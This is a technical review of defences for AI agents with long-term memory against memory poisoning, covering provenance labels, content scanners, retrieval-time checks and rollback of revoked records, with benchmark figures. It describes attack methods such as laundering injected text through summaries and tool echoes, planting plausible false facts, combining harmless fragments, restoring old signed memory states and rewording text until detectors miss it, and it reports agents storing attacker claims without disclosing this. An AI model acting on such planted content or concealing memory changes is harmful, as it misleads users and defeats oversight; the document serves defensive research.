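Experiments with email suggest that more capable models have the same weakness. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, placed one attacker's email among ordinary ones in the inbox of an agent with persistent memory. They counted an attack as a full success only if the agent stored the false claim, its visible reply didn't reveal this, and the claim changed its behaviour in a later session. Attacks fully succeeded in 87.5% of 56 test cases against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 when it checked the inbox in the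 background, and in 71.4% against an agent built on Claude Code's development kit with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Zhang and colleagues obtained these rates with emails they had optimised for the purpose. Simple handwritten attempts never worked against either model. The researchers conclude that the agents stored the claims as authoritative, reusable knowledge rather than as statements from a particular email. None of their four measures counts how many stored notes still named the email, so the share of unattributed notes is unknown.

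In one variation of the test, the user's request asked the agent to list what it had checked and done. The attack then fully succeeded on OpenClaw in only 1.8% of cases, compared with 75.0% for ordinary requests, mainly because the replies disclosed the memory change. The agent still stored the false claim in 67.9% of cases. An attentive user could have deleted it, but nobody reads such a report after a background run. A label that the software assigns when the email arrives doesn't depend on the user's attention or on how the agent phrases its note.

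### Three ways to keep the origin attached

MemLineage records each memory's ancestors to try to preserve the link between a memory and its sources, which summarizing breaks. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* identifies this link as the weak point because a language model judges which sources contributed to a record, and an attacker can suppress that judgement so that the record counts as trusted.

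TMA-NM replaces the judgement with a rule that anything derived from untrusted material is untrusted, regardless of its wording. The monitor, the software that assigns the labels, can't observe what happens inside most tools, so it applies the rule to each call as a whole. A tool's output is no more trusted than the least trusted argument or memory that went into the call. The document converter in the example received a web page, so its output is untrusted. A tool's output is trusted only if the tool is on a list of authoritative sources and all its inputs are trusted.

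To deal with false agreement, TMA-NM ignores how many untrusted records support a claim. An untrusted value can lead to a consequential action only if two independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user approves that specific action. An action gate then checks the action.

The call rule doesn't catch every case in which a tool returns untrusted text. Suppose the firm's supplier directory lets couriers write their own entries. The assistant can query it with trusted input and still receive Alder's text. TMA-NM would label the result correctly only if the operator had kept the directory off the list of authoritative sources. An email account has the same problem, since the firm may own the account while strangers write most of its contents.

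The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, or PPMF, which Xu and colleagues propose, labels each claim in a record separately. For a claim q in a memory m, the rule is

auth(q, m) ≤ min { auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q) },

where supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim and auth is their level in the six-level order. Only an event that the platform itself recorded, such as a user's confirmation for a particular target and type of action, can raise the level. A note might combine Alder's approved status, which came from a web page, with the warehouse's closing time, which came from the manager. Under TMA-NM's rule, the whole note is untrusted. Under PPMF's rule, the closing time keeps the manager's authority.

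This precision requires the software to track which observation supports which claim. PPMF first uses explicit pointers from memories to actions. If there are none, it matches details such as account names, web addresses and file names. When several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the lowest level among them. A claim such as "Alder is reliable" has no such detail to match, so the method works best for values that become arguments of a tool call.

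Xu and colleagues found that PPMF blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in their tests and still allowed actions that the user had confirmed. They say this requires the platform's source, confirmation and risk labels to be intact. Both halves of the design were necessary. Without reliable provenance, the part that checks actions stopped attacks only by rejecting legitimate actions too.

### Malleability and the three theorems

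*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* turns the idea of laundering into a formal property. Let D be a defence that gives every memory item x a label in the order untrusted < agent < trusted. Let 𝒜 be the three laundering transformations and τ any sequence of them, so τ ∈ 𝒜\*. The defence is malleable if there are an x and a τ such that

D(τ(x)) > D(x).

A system is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and every τ. A system that labels the courier page "untrusted" and the assistant's summary of it "agent" is malleable, because summarizing the page once raised the label.

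The theorems concern a security condition called Sec. It holds if no item of untrusted origin ever authorises a consequential action, unless at least k independent trusted sources confirm the value or the user freshly approves that action. The paper describes the memory system in TLA+, a language for modelling how systems change from step to step. A program called TLC then explores every state the model can reach. The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and k = 2. Within it, the paper states three results:

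- Theorem 1 (insufficiency): any gate that decides from a record's content, or from a lineage link that depends on the content, is malleable and can reach a state that violates Sec. TLC's counterexample has three steps: the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it.
- Theorem 2 (necessity): if the system doesn't bind the origin at write time, it can reach a state that violates Sec.
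- Theorem 3 (sufficiency): a gate that binds authority to origin, and raises it only through k independent trusted sources or a fresh approval, is non-malleable and satisfies Sec in all 3,270 reachable states.

As a step towards covering larger systems, the paper also runs TLC from every state that satisfies a somewhat stronger condition, including states the system could never reach, and finds that no single step breaks that condition. The argument extending this result to any number of records and sessions was written by hand, and there is no fully mechanical proof yet.

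The words "any" and "necessity" overstate what the model shows. A setting in the model selects one gate rule at a time, so TLC tests particular rules, not every possible one. A gate that refuses every action never violates Sec, whatever it reads. Theorem 2 shows that the modeled design fails without write-time labels, but not that a quite different design would need them. Theorem 3 holds largely by construction, since the gate permits an action exactly when Sec would allow it.

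The results are still useful to a designer. If the labels are correct and the gate checks them, rewriting, echoing or repeating an untrusted record cannot get it past the gate. An attacker would have to obtain a false label, compromise enough trusted sources or take control of the channel through which the user gives approval.

### How the remedies performed

The paper's benchmark compares five approaches on eight models from six developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's action, such as a payment to the wrong account. The last two columns show how many legitimate actions the defence allowed when trusted sources backed them, and how many it ran without asking when only untrusted material backed them. All figures are percentages.

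| Defence | Direct attack succeeded | Laundering succeeded, mean of three routes | Backed actions allowed | Unbacked actions run without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Single-session tracking | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Content scoring stopped every direct attack but no laundered ones. Lineage stopped attacks that used false agreement, but not those that used summaries or tool echoes. Single-session tracking missed everything stored earlier because it follows untrusted data through only one conversation and treats the memory store as clean. TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts on each route, giving a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 2.0% for each route's attack success rate.

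The lineage result depends on how the system treats records whose ancestry it can't establish. The main benchmark used a version that trusts them. In a further test on three models, this version let through 78% of summary attacks and 74% of tool-echo attacks. A default-deny version, which distrusts records with unclear ancestry, let through none of the summary attacks but still 74% of the echo attacks, because the echoed text has a real link to a trusted tool. It also blocked every legitimate action whose ancestry was unclear, while the permissive version allowed them all. A lineage system could block the echo attacks by also tracking what went into each tool call. The paper counts such a system as a form of TMA-NM, so the result is evidence against one way of computing lineage, not against keeping ancestry records.

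The scenarios above ran on a memory store built for the benchmark. Mem0, a memory framework that developers use in production, is a harder test for labels because it extracts facts with a language model and rewrites what it stores. TMA-NM kept its labels in a separate append-only record that Mem0 couldn't alter. Across six models and 96 attack runs, the undefended agent carried out the attacker's action in 50% of cases and the agent with TMA-NM in none. Each agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. TMA-NM also blocked all 1,152 attempts based on four attacks from other researchers' papers. Without a defence, 38.2% of these attempts succeeded.

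These numbers come from a preprint by a single author, Yedidel Louck of Ariel University, who designed TMA-NM, wrote the benchmark and rebuilt the competing defences. Some of the rebuilt versions seem certain to fail. The content scorer approves an action if any supporting record looks harmless or if two records agree, so false agreement always passes. Single-session tracking relies on the memory being clean, but the benchmark poisons it. A separate test with a language model as the content judge produced lower attack rates but also blocked legitimate actions. The table is therefore better evidence that TMA-NM resists laundering than of how badly MemLineage or any other named product would perform.

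TMA-NM's zeros also depend on correct labels, which the monitor supplied in every run. In a test with compromised sources, 67% of attacks succeeded once the attacker controlled two independent trusted sources, the number that TMA-NM requires by default. The monitor must also identify which retrieved record supplied the account number in a payment. In a deployed system with an opaque model, this requires tracking individual values through the model's processing. One of the supporting studies matched text instead, which the paper concedes an attacker could evade by disguising the value. A model might also assemble a dangerous value from several harmless-looking fragments, and no existing label would describe the result.

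### What stays usable when distrust spreads

Inherited labels can mark nearly all of an agent's memory as untrusted. Suppose the manager's assistant reads a few web pages in most sessions. If each session summary takes the label of the least trusted text in the session, nearly every summary will be labeled untrusted within days. The label then can't distinguish the manager's instructions from a stranger's advertising, and an operator may be tempted to switch the check off.

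How far distrust spreads depends on what "derived from" means. The safe interpretation counts everything in the context window when the model wrote the note, because any of it could have influenced the wording, but this spreads distrust the fastest. Asking the model which sources it used would keep more notes trusted, but planted text could influence the answer. Designers can partly avoid this tradeoff by summarising the user's messages and the outside material in separate model calls. The summary of the user's messages then has only trusted inputs and keeps the user's label. This requires an extra call and loses connections between the two, such as which of the couriers on the page the manager liked.

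An agent can still use an untrusted record in limited ways. Under PPMF, it can use external memory to read and look things up, but that memory alone can't determine which page it visits or cause it to send a message or make a purchase. TMA-NM lets untrusted memories appear in answers together with their origin. The assistant could still tell the manager that, according to a web page from March, Alder is her approved carrier, and she would probably notice the mistake. Untrusted text can therefore still bias an answer that leads to no action, a risk that TMA-NM reduces but doesn't remove.

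TMA-NM measured the loss for actions. Without the rule that lets trusted sources vouch for an untrusted value, attack success stayed at 0%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. With the rule, the agent completed no fewer legitimate tasks than an undefended agent. However, the test scenarios supplied trusted sources that could vouch. In practice, a small firm may have no second system that can confirm a new courier's account number, and the paper leaves open how often two independent sources exist for routine actions.

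In that case the assistant has to ask the manager. Under TMA-NM, her approval covers one action with one recipient and one amount, and the software discards it after use. The record about Alder remains untrusted, so the assistant asks her again for every parcel. People who are asked too often learn to click "yes" without reading. PPMF's design allows a confirmation with a wider scope, such as all payments to one recipient below a set amount until a certain date, but the experiments used only a confirmed-or-not flag. A wider scope reduces the number of questions, but one careless "yes" then covers more payments.

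## Scanning memory content for malicious text

An origin label gives everything on a courier's web page the same low trust, whether it is a correct telephone number or a planted command. Content inspection can tell the two apart. It can also catch a command that arrives under a trusted label, such as the one behind a "Summarize with AI" button.

Recall is the share of malicious items that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. A detector that flags everything has perfect recall, and one that flags nothing has no false positives, so judging a detector well requires both numbers.

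### Types of detector

The simplest detectors match patterns. A developer writes rules for suspicious wording, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, and the software searches each record for it. This is fast, but the rules miss any wording that the developer didn't anticipate.

A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from labelled examples to separate attacks from harmless text. Examples include ProtectAI's detector, which is built on the DeBERTa model, and Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2. Classifiers recognise wordings that no rule lists, but they can also learn to react to words that are common in attacks, regardless of what the writer meant. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a language model finds a text, which helps against attacks that contain garbled strings. It suits memory records poorly because it rates ordinary web addresses and configuration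 values as improbable, but not a planted sentence in plain English.

A general-purpose LLM can also be prompted to judge whether a record is safe to store. LLM judges handle paraphrases better, but they are slow. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, a call to the judge took about two seconds. A judge also has to read the attacker's text, which may be written to influence the verdict.

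Other detectors compare a record with existing memories. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, test a simple version that runs when the agent writes a record. For a new record x and a trusted memory m already in the store, it computes a risk

r(x, m) = min(1, 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u),

where a measures how many words the two share, s measures whether details such as email addresses or domains differ, and u registers words of change such as "replace" or "switch". The check rejects x if its highest risk against any trusted memory exceeds 0.58. A planted note that changes a supplier's email address would score high, but so would the manager's own correction of that address.

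### Before storage or before use

A scan at write time runs once per record and keeps harmful text out of the store. It can also examine the source text, such as the courier page, where a planted command is still present before the assistant summarises it. A scanner that reads only the finished note finds just a plain statement that Alder is the approved carrier. However, a write-time scan can't take into account which request will later retrieve the record, or which other records will be retrieved with it.

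At retrieval, the scanner can read the request and all the retrieved records together. It can also apply rules that developers wrote after the agent stored the records. However, the scan delays every request, and the agent may have already rewritten the text and removed the signs that a detector looks for.

### The case for scanning

Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends scanning to anyone who builds an agent with memory. Its *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* rates the risk of not scanning as high. Text can enter memory from the user, tools, other agents, and consolidation, in which the system merges or summarises stored content. Developers who scan only the user's input leave text from the other sources unchecked.

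AWS describes a pipeline that starts with a format check, which rejects records that are too long or have missing fields. A filter then looks for injection attempts and forbidden topics, and another check flags text that doesn't fit the current task. The filter should run before the text enters short-term storage and again before consolidation, so that the second scan can catch what the first one missed. The system blocks clearly harmful records and quarantines ambiguous ones for a person to review, along with the session, time and source. A sudden rise in the rejection rate may reveal an attack in progress.

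AWS sells the filter it recommends, and the guidance gives no detection rates. Other researchers' tests do show that scanning can reduce successful attacks. In Gao and colleagues' benchmark, using an LLM judge to check memories as they were written lowered the share of tasks in which the agent followed the attacker from 62.6% to 17.8%. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested eight models, each as the judge of its own memories. With seven of them, at most 1% of undisguised attacks succeeded. The eighth, GPT-5, flagged nothing, and 52% of the attacks succeeded, the same share as without a judge.

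### How Aegis screens a record

Karunanidhi's memory layer, Aegis, screens every record in four stages before storing it. A record counts as flagged if any stage flags it.

1. Input validation checks the text's length and encoding, and the size and nesting of its metadata.
2. A detector for sensitive data looks for personal information, passwords, access keys and card numbers. Its purpose is to keep secrets out of memory.
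3. Injection rules look for attempts to override instructions, change the model's role or send data out.
4. An LLM classifier examines the record, but only if it has an untrusted or unknown origin, if other agents will share it, or if stage 3 flagged it without rejecting it. Aegis rejects the record if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.8. A lower score above a set threshold only adds a flag.

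Karunanidhi tested this pipeline and several other detectors on 263 direct injections, in which the attacker addresses the model, and 250 indirect ones, in which a tool returns material containing the attack. The harmless texts included 750 ordinary instructions and 339 sentences with trigger words (words that often appear in attacks). All results are percentages.

| Detector | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | Harmless texts with trigger words flagged | Ordinary texts flagged |
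|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few simple patterns | 14.4 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector | 41.4 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 3.9 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7 | 93.2 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4 | 62.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Aegis, all stages, with Haiku 4.5 | 74.1 | 83.2 | 3.5 | 0.1 |

The full pipeline does well on attacks that contain instructions. It wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless texts that contain trigger words, while ProtectAI's detector and LLM Guard, both based on DeBERTa, each flag 42.8%. An assistant that helps with computer security would lose much of what it needs to remember if it used either of these detectors, because its notes often contain such words.

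Before the LLM classifier runs, Aegis catches 155 of the 250 indirect injections. The sensitive-data detector caught all 155, because those attacks happened to contain strings that look like passwords or keys, and the injection rules caught none. Judging by these tests, an attacker who left out such strings would get past stages 1 to 3. The rules did catch some direct injections, but only the few simple patterns in the table's first row.

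Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 93.2% of indirect injections on its own, but only 83.2% as the last stage of Aegis. The pipeline may have used a different prompt or threshold, or may not have called the model for every record. Either way, the model provides most of the pipeline's ability to recognise instructions, while the earlier stages mainly catch secrets and malformed input.

### Why plain false statements pass

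This pipeline rejected none of Karunanidhi's 360 false statements. To produce them, he took 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark for the memory of chat assistants, and gave a language model each question with its true answer. The model invented a plausible false answer and wrote three short exchanges asserting it. For example, one user has 20 playlists on a music service, and the planted exchange gives the number as 15. The model wrote each set in a single pass, with no attempt to evade detection. The planted exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory and reduced the share of questions answered correctly from 85% to 30%.

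Karunanidhi's argument that any scanner would need the correct answers holds up well for private facts. Suppose one user has 15 playlists and another has 20. A scanner that receives only the sentence "you have 15 playlists" must treat it the same way for both users, although it is true for one and false for the other. If an attacker's false statements look like true ones in general, the scanner will flag both at the same rate, so its recall on the false ones will equal its false positive rate. A screen that flags 0.1% of ordinary text should therefore refuse, on average, fewer than one of 360 such statements, which fits the result.

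A language model could flag a record that gets a public fact wrong, such as the capital of Australia. It has learned a great deal about subjects like geography and medicine from its training, though not which courier a small firm has approved. Flagging the error would still be consistent with Karunanidhi's claim that detection generally needs knowledge from outside the record, since the model would be using what it learned in training.

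False statements can also show signs of how they were produced. Karunanidhi's false statements come in threes and reuse the wording of the question. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das use the metadata of whole batches of records because coordinated attacks leave signs there that a check of the content alone would miss. This method detects coordination rather than falsehood, so it would probably miss a single well-placed false statement.

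A scanner could also compare each statement with the rest of the memory. The true number of playlists was already in the store, so the planted number contradicted it. But users change their playlists, couriers and addresses, and a legitimate update contradicts the old record in the same way. The comparison shows that something changed, but to decide which version to believe, the system needs a date, an origin or a person to ask.

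The experiment is weaker evidence than the argument. Aegis was built to look for secrets and instructions, not to check facts, so a result of zero would be expected. Other detectors have caught some attacks that contain no command, as PromptArmor did in Dash and colleagues' tests. Detectors can therefore catch some suspicious statements, but an attacker who makes a false statement ordinary enough leaves them nothing to detect.

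### What a stricter threshold costs

If a judge scores each record for maliciousness, lowering the score at which it blocks makes it stricter. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* tested how much this helps against laundered attacks. An LLM judge scored memories from 0 to 100, and the test varied the blocking threshold over the whole range. The test covered three models, 81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions.

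| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed, of 27 | Laundered attacks that succeeded, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none |
| 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 20 | 23 | 15 |
| 50 | 24 | 18 |
| 75 | all | 21 |
| 100 | all | 45 |

The judge stopped every attack only when it blocked everything. At the strictest setting that still allowed all legitimate actions, 21 of the 81 attacks (25.9%) succeeded. Between these extremes, each gain in security meant blocking more legitimate actions. To get attack success below 5%, the operator would have to block two thirds of them.

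The paper concludes that laundered and legitimate records look alike to a judge, so no threshold can separate them. That seems right for the judges in this test, but it included only 81 attacks, so the 95% confidence interval around 25.9% runs from about 18% to 36%. The quality of the judge also matters a lot. In the paper's larger test, which varied how obvious the planted text's purpose was, no attack succeeded and no legitimate work was lost when Claude Opus 4.1 was the judge.

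The table also shows that lowering the threshold from 100 to 75 cut successful attacks by more than half without blocking any of the 27 legitimate actions. A judge at that setting is worth using if another defense handles the remaining quarter of attacks.

### Records that are harmful only together

A scanner that judges one record at a time can also fail when no single record is malicious. Suppose the assistant saves three notes over a month: the firm has two couriers on its list, the newer one is faster, and the newer one is Alder. Each note could be true, and none contains an instruction, but if the assistant retrieves all three, it may book Alder for an urgent parcel without comparing prices.

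Gao and colleagues built 253 cases of this kind. Another 353 use a single record that is harmful by itself, such as a false notice that a service has moved to a new address. In the remaining 621, a record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the end-of-month report. The researchers tested ten models with three types of memory store. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the agent's response matched the attacker's goal.

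| Defence | All cases | One harmful record | Several records combined | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Prompt Guard classifier | 27.7 | 12.6 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| LLM judge at write time | 17.8 | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |
| Consistency check at write time | 20.1 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Consistency check, novelty filter and source weighting | 10.7 | 3.9 | 11.6 | 14.2 |

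Compared with no defence, the consistency check reduces successful attacks by about 89% when they use one harmful record, but by only 56% when they combine several. For the LLM judge, the reductions are 73% and 57%. The judge reduces successful attacks that use dormant records by 75%, about as much as those that use openly harmful ones. Gao and colleagues describe both combined and dormant records as a structural blind spot of write-time checks, but the judge's results support this more clearly for combined records.

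To confirm that the combination caused the harm, Gao and colleagues removed records from the retrieved set and compared the agent's answers. Let Δᵢ be the change in the answer when record i is missing, and Δᵢⱼ the change when both i and j are missing. The interaction is

Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

If the harmful answer needs both records, removing either one changes it, so each of the three terms is 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ω is 1. If the records act independently, their effects add up and Ω is 0. The measured average was 0.176, so the fragments interacted, though often only partly. Removing all the planted fragments together corrected 88.9% of the corrupted answers.

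Attacks that combine records work only if the agent retrieves all the fragments at once. With write-time defences in place, 38.6% of these attacks got their fragments into memory but failed because the agent didn't retrieve them all. The agent retrieved only three records per request in these experiments, and one that retrieves more would presumably bring the fragments together more often.

The defences behind the success rates in the table can also refuse legitimate records, a drawback the main test doesn't fully measure. Where a defence had an adjustable threshold, Gao and colleagues set it aiming to keep 85% of clean memories, and so to refuse about 15%. The consistency check and novelty filter let the clean background records through without inspection, so high accuracy on clean tasks is little evidence of how many genuine updates they would refuse. In a separate control, a defence that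 rejected every new record reduced successful attacks to 3.7%, but the agent then completed only 2.2% of the tasks that depended on a legitimate update.

### Comparing memories at retrieval with A-MemGuard

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, move the check to the moment of use. They cite an earlier benchmark in which LLM-based detectors missed 66% of poisoned memory entries, and attribute this to the practice of judging each entry without its context. Their system judges a memory by where it leads the agent in a particular task:

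1. It retrieves several memories related to the request, four in the main experiments.
2. The model reasons about the request from each memory separately, and the system reduces each line of reasoning to a chain of things and relations.
3. A score measures how far each chain departs from the others. The system drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. It saves the rejected chains as "lessons". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with them and revises the plan if it resembles one.

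When the manager asks her assistant to send a parcel, three of its memories might lead it to compare prices, while the note about Alder leads it to book immediately. A-MemGuard would drop the note for this request, even though nothing in the note's wording is suspicious.

In *A-MemGuard*, Wei and colleagues report that their defence cuts attack success by over 95%. On a medical-records agent, the share of attacks that succeeded at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2%. The share that achieved their final goal fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and the retrieval method. On a question-answering agent, the share that achieved their final goal fell from 28–54% to 18–43%. Some of those remaining successes may be ordinary wrong answers, since even without a defence, more attacks were usually counted as achieving their final goal than as succeeding at retrieval.

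The system did better against an attack that plants records through normal queries, as MINJA does. It cut the attack's success rate from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama 3.1 8B. An LLM that audited records individually only cut it to 57% and 60%, respectively, and a classifier and a perplexity filter made almost no difference on GPT-4o-mini. These results support the idea that comparison catches attacks that individual checks miss.

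Each request needs extra reasoning for every retrieved memory, so the user waits longer and the operator pays for more model calls. Accuracy without an attack changed little in some settings and improved in others, but fell by up to 12 percentage points on the medical agent. In one test, attack success fell from 42% with two retrieved memories to 4% with eight, but using eight requires eight separate lines of reasoning per request.

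The method relies on most of the retrieved memories being sound. Karamchandani and colleagues report that it fails when an attacker fills the store with forged entries that agree with each other, because the forgeries then become the consensus. A few forgeries may be enough. Karunanidhi planted three statements per question, which would be a majority if A-MemGuard retrieved all three among its four memories. The method can also treat honest records as suspect. If the manager approves a new courier, her note will differ from the older memories.

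A-MemGuard may also miss the three notes about the couriers, because it reasons from each memory separately. Each note on its own leads to a harmless conclusion, and the booking follows only from all three together. A scanner would have to examine groups of records to detect the combination, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of records.

### How many alarms are real

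Most of what an agent writes to memory is harmless, so even a very low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Let π be the share of writes that are malicious, R the detector's recall and F its false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a company's agents write 100,000 records in a month, and 10 of them are malicious. The full Aegis pipeline has a recall of 0.832 on indirect injections and a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary text. At those rates, it would raise about 8 true alarms and 100 false ones, so only about 8% of the alarms would be real. The other two malicious records would enter the store, where agents could retrieve them repeatedly.

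The next table repeats the calculation with other rates from Karunanidhi's tests.

| Detector and kind of text | Malicious records caught, of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis, ordinary text | 8 | 100 |
| Aegis, text with trigger words | 8 | 3,500 |
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa detector, ordinary text | 7 | 3,900 |

One person could read about 108 short flagged records a month in a few hours, so quarantine as AWS describes it would work at that volume. With several thousand alarms, reviewers would find one malicious record among hundreds of harmless ones and would probably start approving records without reading them. If the software rejected flagged records automatically instead, users would lose thousands of legitimate memories without knowing why their assistant forgets things. At the 15% refusal rate that Gao and colleagues aimed for, users would lose about 15,000.

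The 0.1% rate is uncertain because it comes from a single flagged text among 750. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.02% and 0.75%, or 20 to 750 false alarms per 100,000 texts. The rate was similar in a larger sample. While loading 124,462 ordinary chat records into the test memory, Aegis refused 109 (0.088%) as suspected leaks of passwords or keys. However, those records came through a trusted channel, for which Aegis normally skips the LLM classifier. A company can measure its own rate by running the detector on a few thousand of its existing records before letting it reject anything.

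The share of alarms that are false also depends on the assumed number of malicious records. If only one write in 100,000 is malicious, the company gets about 120 false alarms for each real one. During an attack that plants 1,000 records, most alarms would be real.

### What happens when attackers adapt

A detector's published recall is measured on a fixed set of attacks. Real attackers can reword their text until the detector misses it, and the available evidence suggests that detectors then perform worse, sometimes much worse.

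In 2025, Wei and colleagues tested three ordinary detectors against AgentPoison, an attack that uses automated search to optimise the planted records and the phrase that triggers them. Without a defence, the attack reached its final goal on the medical agent every time. With an LLM auditor, its success rate stayed at 100% in three of four configurations and fell to 72% in the fourth. Neither a trained classifier nor a perplexity filter brought the rate below 91%. AgentPoison optimises its text mainly for retrieval, so an attacker who also optimised it to evade the detectors might succeed more often.

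*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* compared the same judges on blatant attacks, disguised attacks and attacks with forged confirmations, such as a claim that the finance department has verified a payment. The attack success rates below are averages over eight models.

| Style of attack | Without a defence (%) | With an LLM judge (%) | Share of successful attacks that the judge removed (%) |
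|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 43.8 | 6.5 | 85 |
| Disguised | 27.6 | 12.2 | 56 |
| Forged confirmation | 22.2 | 12.9 | 42 |

Disguised attacks worked less often than blatant ones on an undefended agent, but about twice as often once a judge was in place. The attackers who forged confirmations knew how TMA-NM works and were trying to defeat it, not the judge, so these results don't measure how much worse a judge would do against someone who targeted it directly.

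Karamchandani and colleagues' Reasoning Guard was tested against such an attacker and gave no significant protection. Karunanidhi planned a similar test of Aegis but didn't complete it. He therefore makes no claim about how well the pipeline would resist such an attacker, and treats his defence results as upper bounds.

An attacker who can obtain a copy of a classifier can try thousands of wordings on their own computer and send only one that passes. A hosted filter with private rules slows this down, especially if the operator limits repeated attempts and watches for a rise in rejections. A developer who relies on a public classifier should assume that serious attackers have already tested their text against it.

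## Withholding expired and revoked memories

Content inspection can't catch the manager's old rule allowing uninsured parcels, because only its status has changed. The system needs a freshness check to keep the rule from reaching the model.

### Six ways to track whether a record still holds

Designers have six mechanisms to choose from, and one system can use several of them.

- Expiry time: the software stops returning a record after a set date. "Collect parcels from the side door this week" expires on Sunday.
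- Decay with age: the software lowers a record's retrieval score over time, for example by multiplying its similarity to the request by 2^(−a/h), where a is its age and h a half-life. With a half-life of 30 days, a note with a similarity of 0.8 scores only 0.2 after 60 days.
- Validity interval: the record has a start and an end, so the agent can also answer questions about the past. The firm's contract with its previous carrier ran from January 2025 to February 2026.
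- Replacement: a newer record on the same subject takes over. When the warehouse starts closing at 18:00 instead of 17:00, the software returns only the new time.
- Explicit revocation: somebody withdraws a record, with or without a replacement, and the software marks it. The manager does this with her rule on uninsured parcels.
- Version counter: the software numbers each successive state of the whole memory and refuses any state older than the latest. If someone restores state 41 when the latest is 57, the agent won't load it.

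Decay is the weakest of these because it never withholds anything outright. A store that returns the ten best matches will still return a very old record if fewer than ten others score higher. Returning old records is acceptable for preferences but not for permissions.

Replacement depends on recognising that two records concern the same thing, and similarity scores are a poor guide to this. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) compared pairs of facts and found that contradictions had a mean similarity to the original of 0.812, slightly higher than the 0.800 for restatements. Changing "port 8000" to "port 8080", for example, alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does. MemStrata, a memory system from Yadav's company, therefore breaks each statement into subject, relation and value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value,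 MemStrata ends the old record's validity interval and links it to the new record.

In four tests with changing facts about software, a model that had to answer gave the outdated value 15–40% of the time with ordinary similarity search and at most 3% of the time with MemStrata. The test statements followed simple templates with one changing value, and Yadav acknowledges that results on messier language depend on how well the system extracts the three parts.

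### Restoring an old state with a valid signature

Signatures don't stop an attacker from restoring an older version of the memory, because the system signed that version too. *ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with a project file that first approved an outside code-review service and later revoked the approval for confidential work. The attacker, who had access to the machine's storage, stopped the agent and restored the earlier files, which contained nothing malicious for a defence to detect. When asked to send a confidential patch to the currently authorised service, the undefended agent sent it to the revoked one in all ten trials. Agents protected by MemLineage, which signs every record, or by one of three other defences also did so in all ten. With A-MemGuard, it happened in seven.

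Computer security already has a remedy, which *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes for cloud applications. The system hashes each stored object, combines the hashes into one digest, attaches the current value of a hardware counter that can only increase, and signs the result. When the system loads the data, it checks the signature and compares the signed counter value with the hardware's. An old state passes the signature check but fails the comparison because its counter value is too low.

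The counter has to be outside the state it protects, or the attacker will restore an old counter along with the old memory. ElephantAgent goes further and keeps a full ledger of approved states on replicated trusted hardware, away from the agent's machine. It compares the agent's memory with the latest entry before each cycle of planning and action. This check blocked all ten attempted restorations. Coding tasks took 2% to 7% longer, after Jin and colleagues removed variation in the model's response time. However, if the agent saves a planted note through the normal write path, the note becomes part of the latest approved state.

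*Opal* (2026), a design for private AI memory, uses a counter in a similar way to reject repeated requests.

Operators also restore backups for good reasons, and can revive a revoked permission by accident. *Always-On Agents* (2026) warns of this and found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed provide any way to roll memory back. Lin and colleagues specify what a safe restoration at time t to an earlier point t₀ should produce:

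L(rollback(M_t, t₀)) = P_t(L(M_{t₀})),

where L is the part of the memory in active use and P_t applies the deletions and access rules in force today. In practice, the list of revocations must survive separately from the backup, so that the operator can apply it again before the agent restarts.

### What five memory systems did with revoked policies

The mechanisms help only if the software enforces them on every read. Shen and colleagues tested this in Graphiti, Zep, Mem0, langmem and cognee. They loaded each system with an outdated policy and its replacement. In eight of the nine scenarios, the old policy permits something the new one forbids, such as sending personal data to outside vendors. In the ninth, the outdated record is a command to grant access.

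An ordinary question then triggers a search, usually for ten records. One of nine models reads the text of the results, without their dates or status, and chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. Each model runs through each scenario ten times, giving 810 trials for each combination of system and defence.

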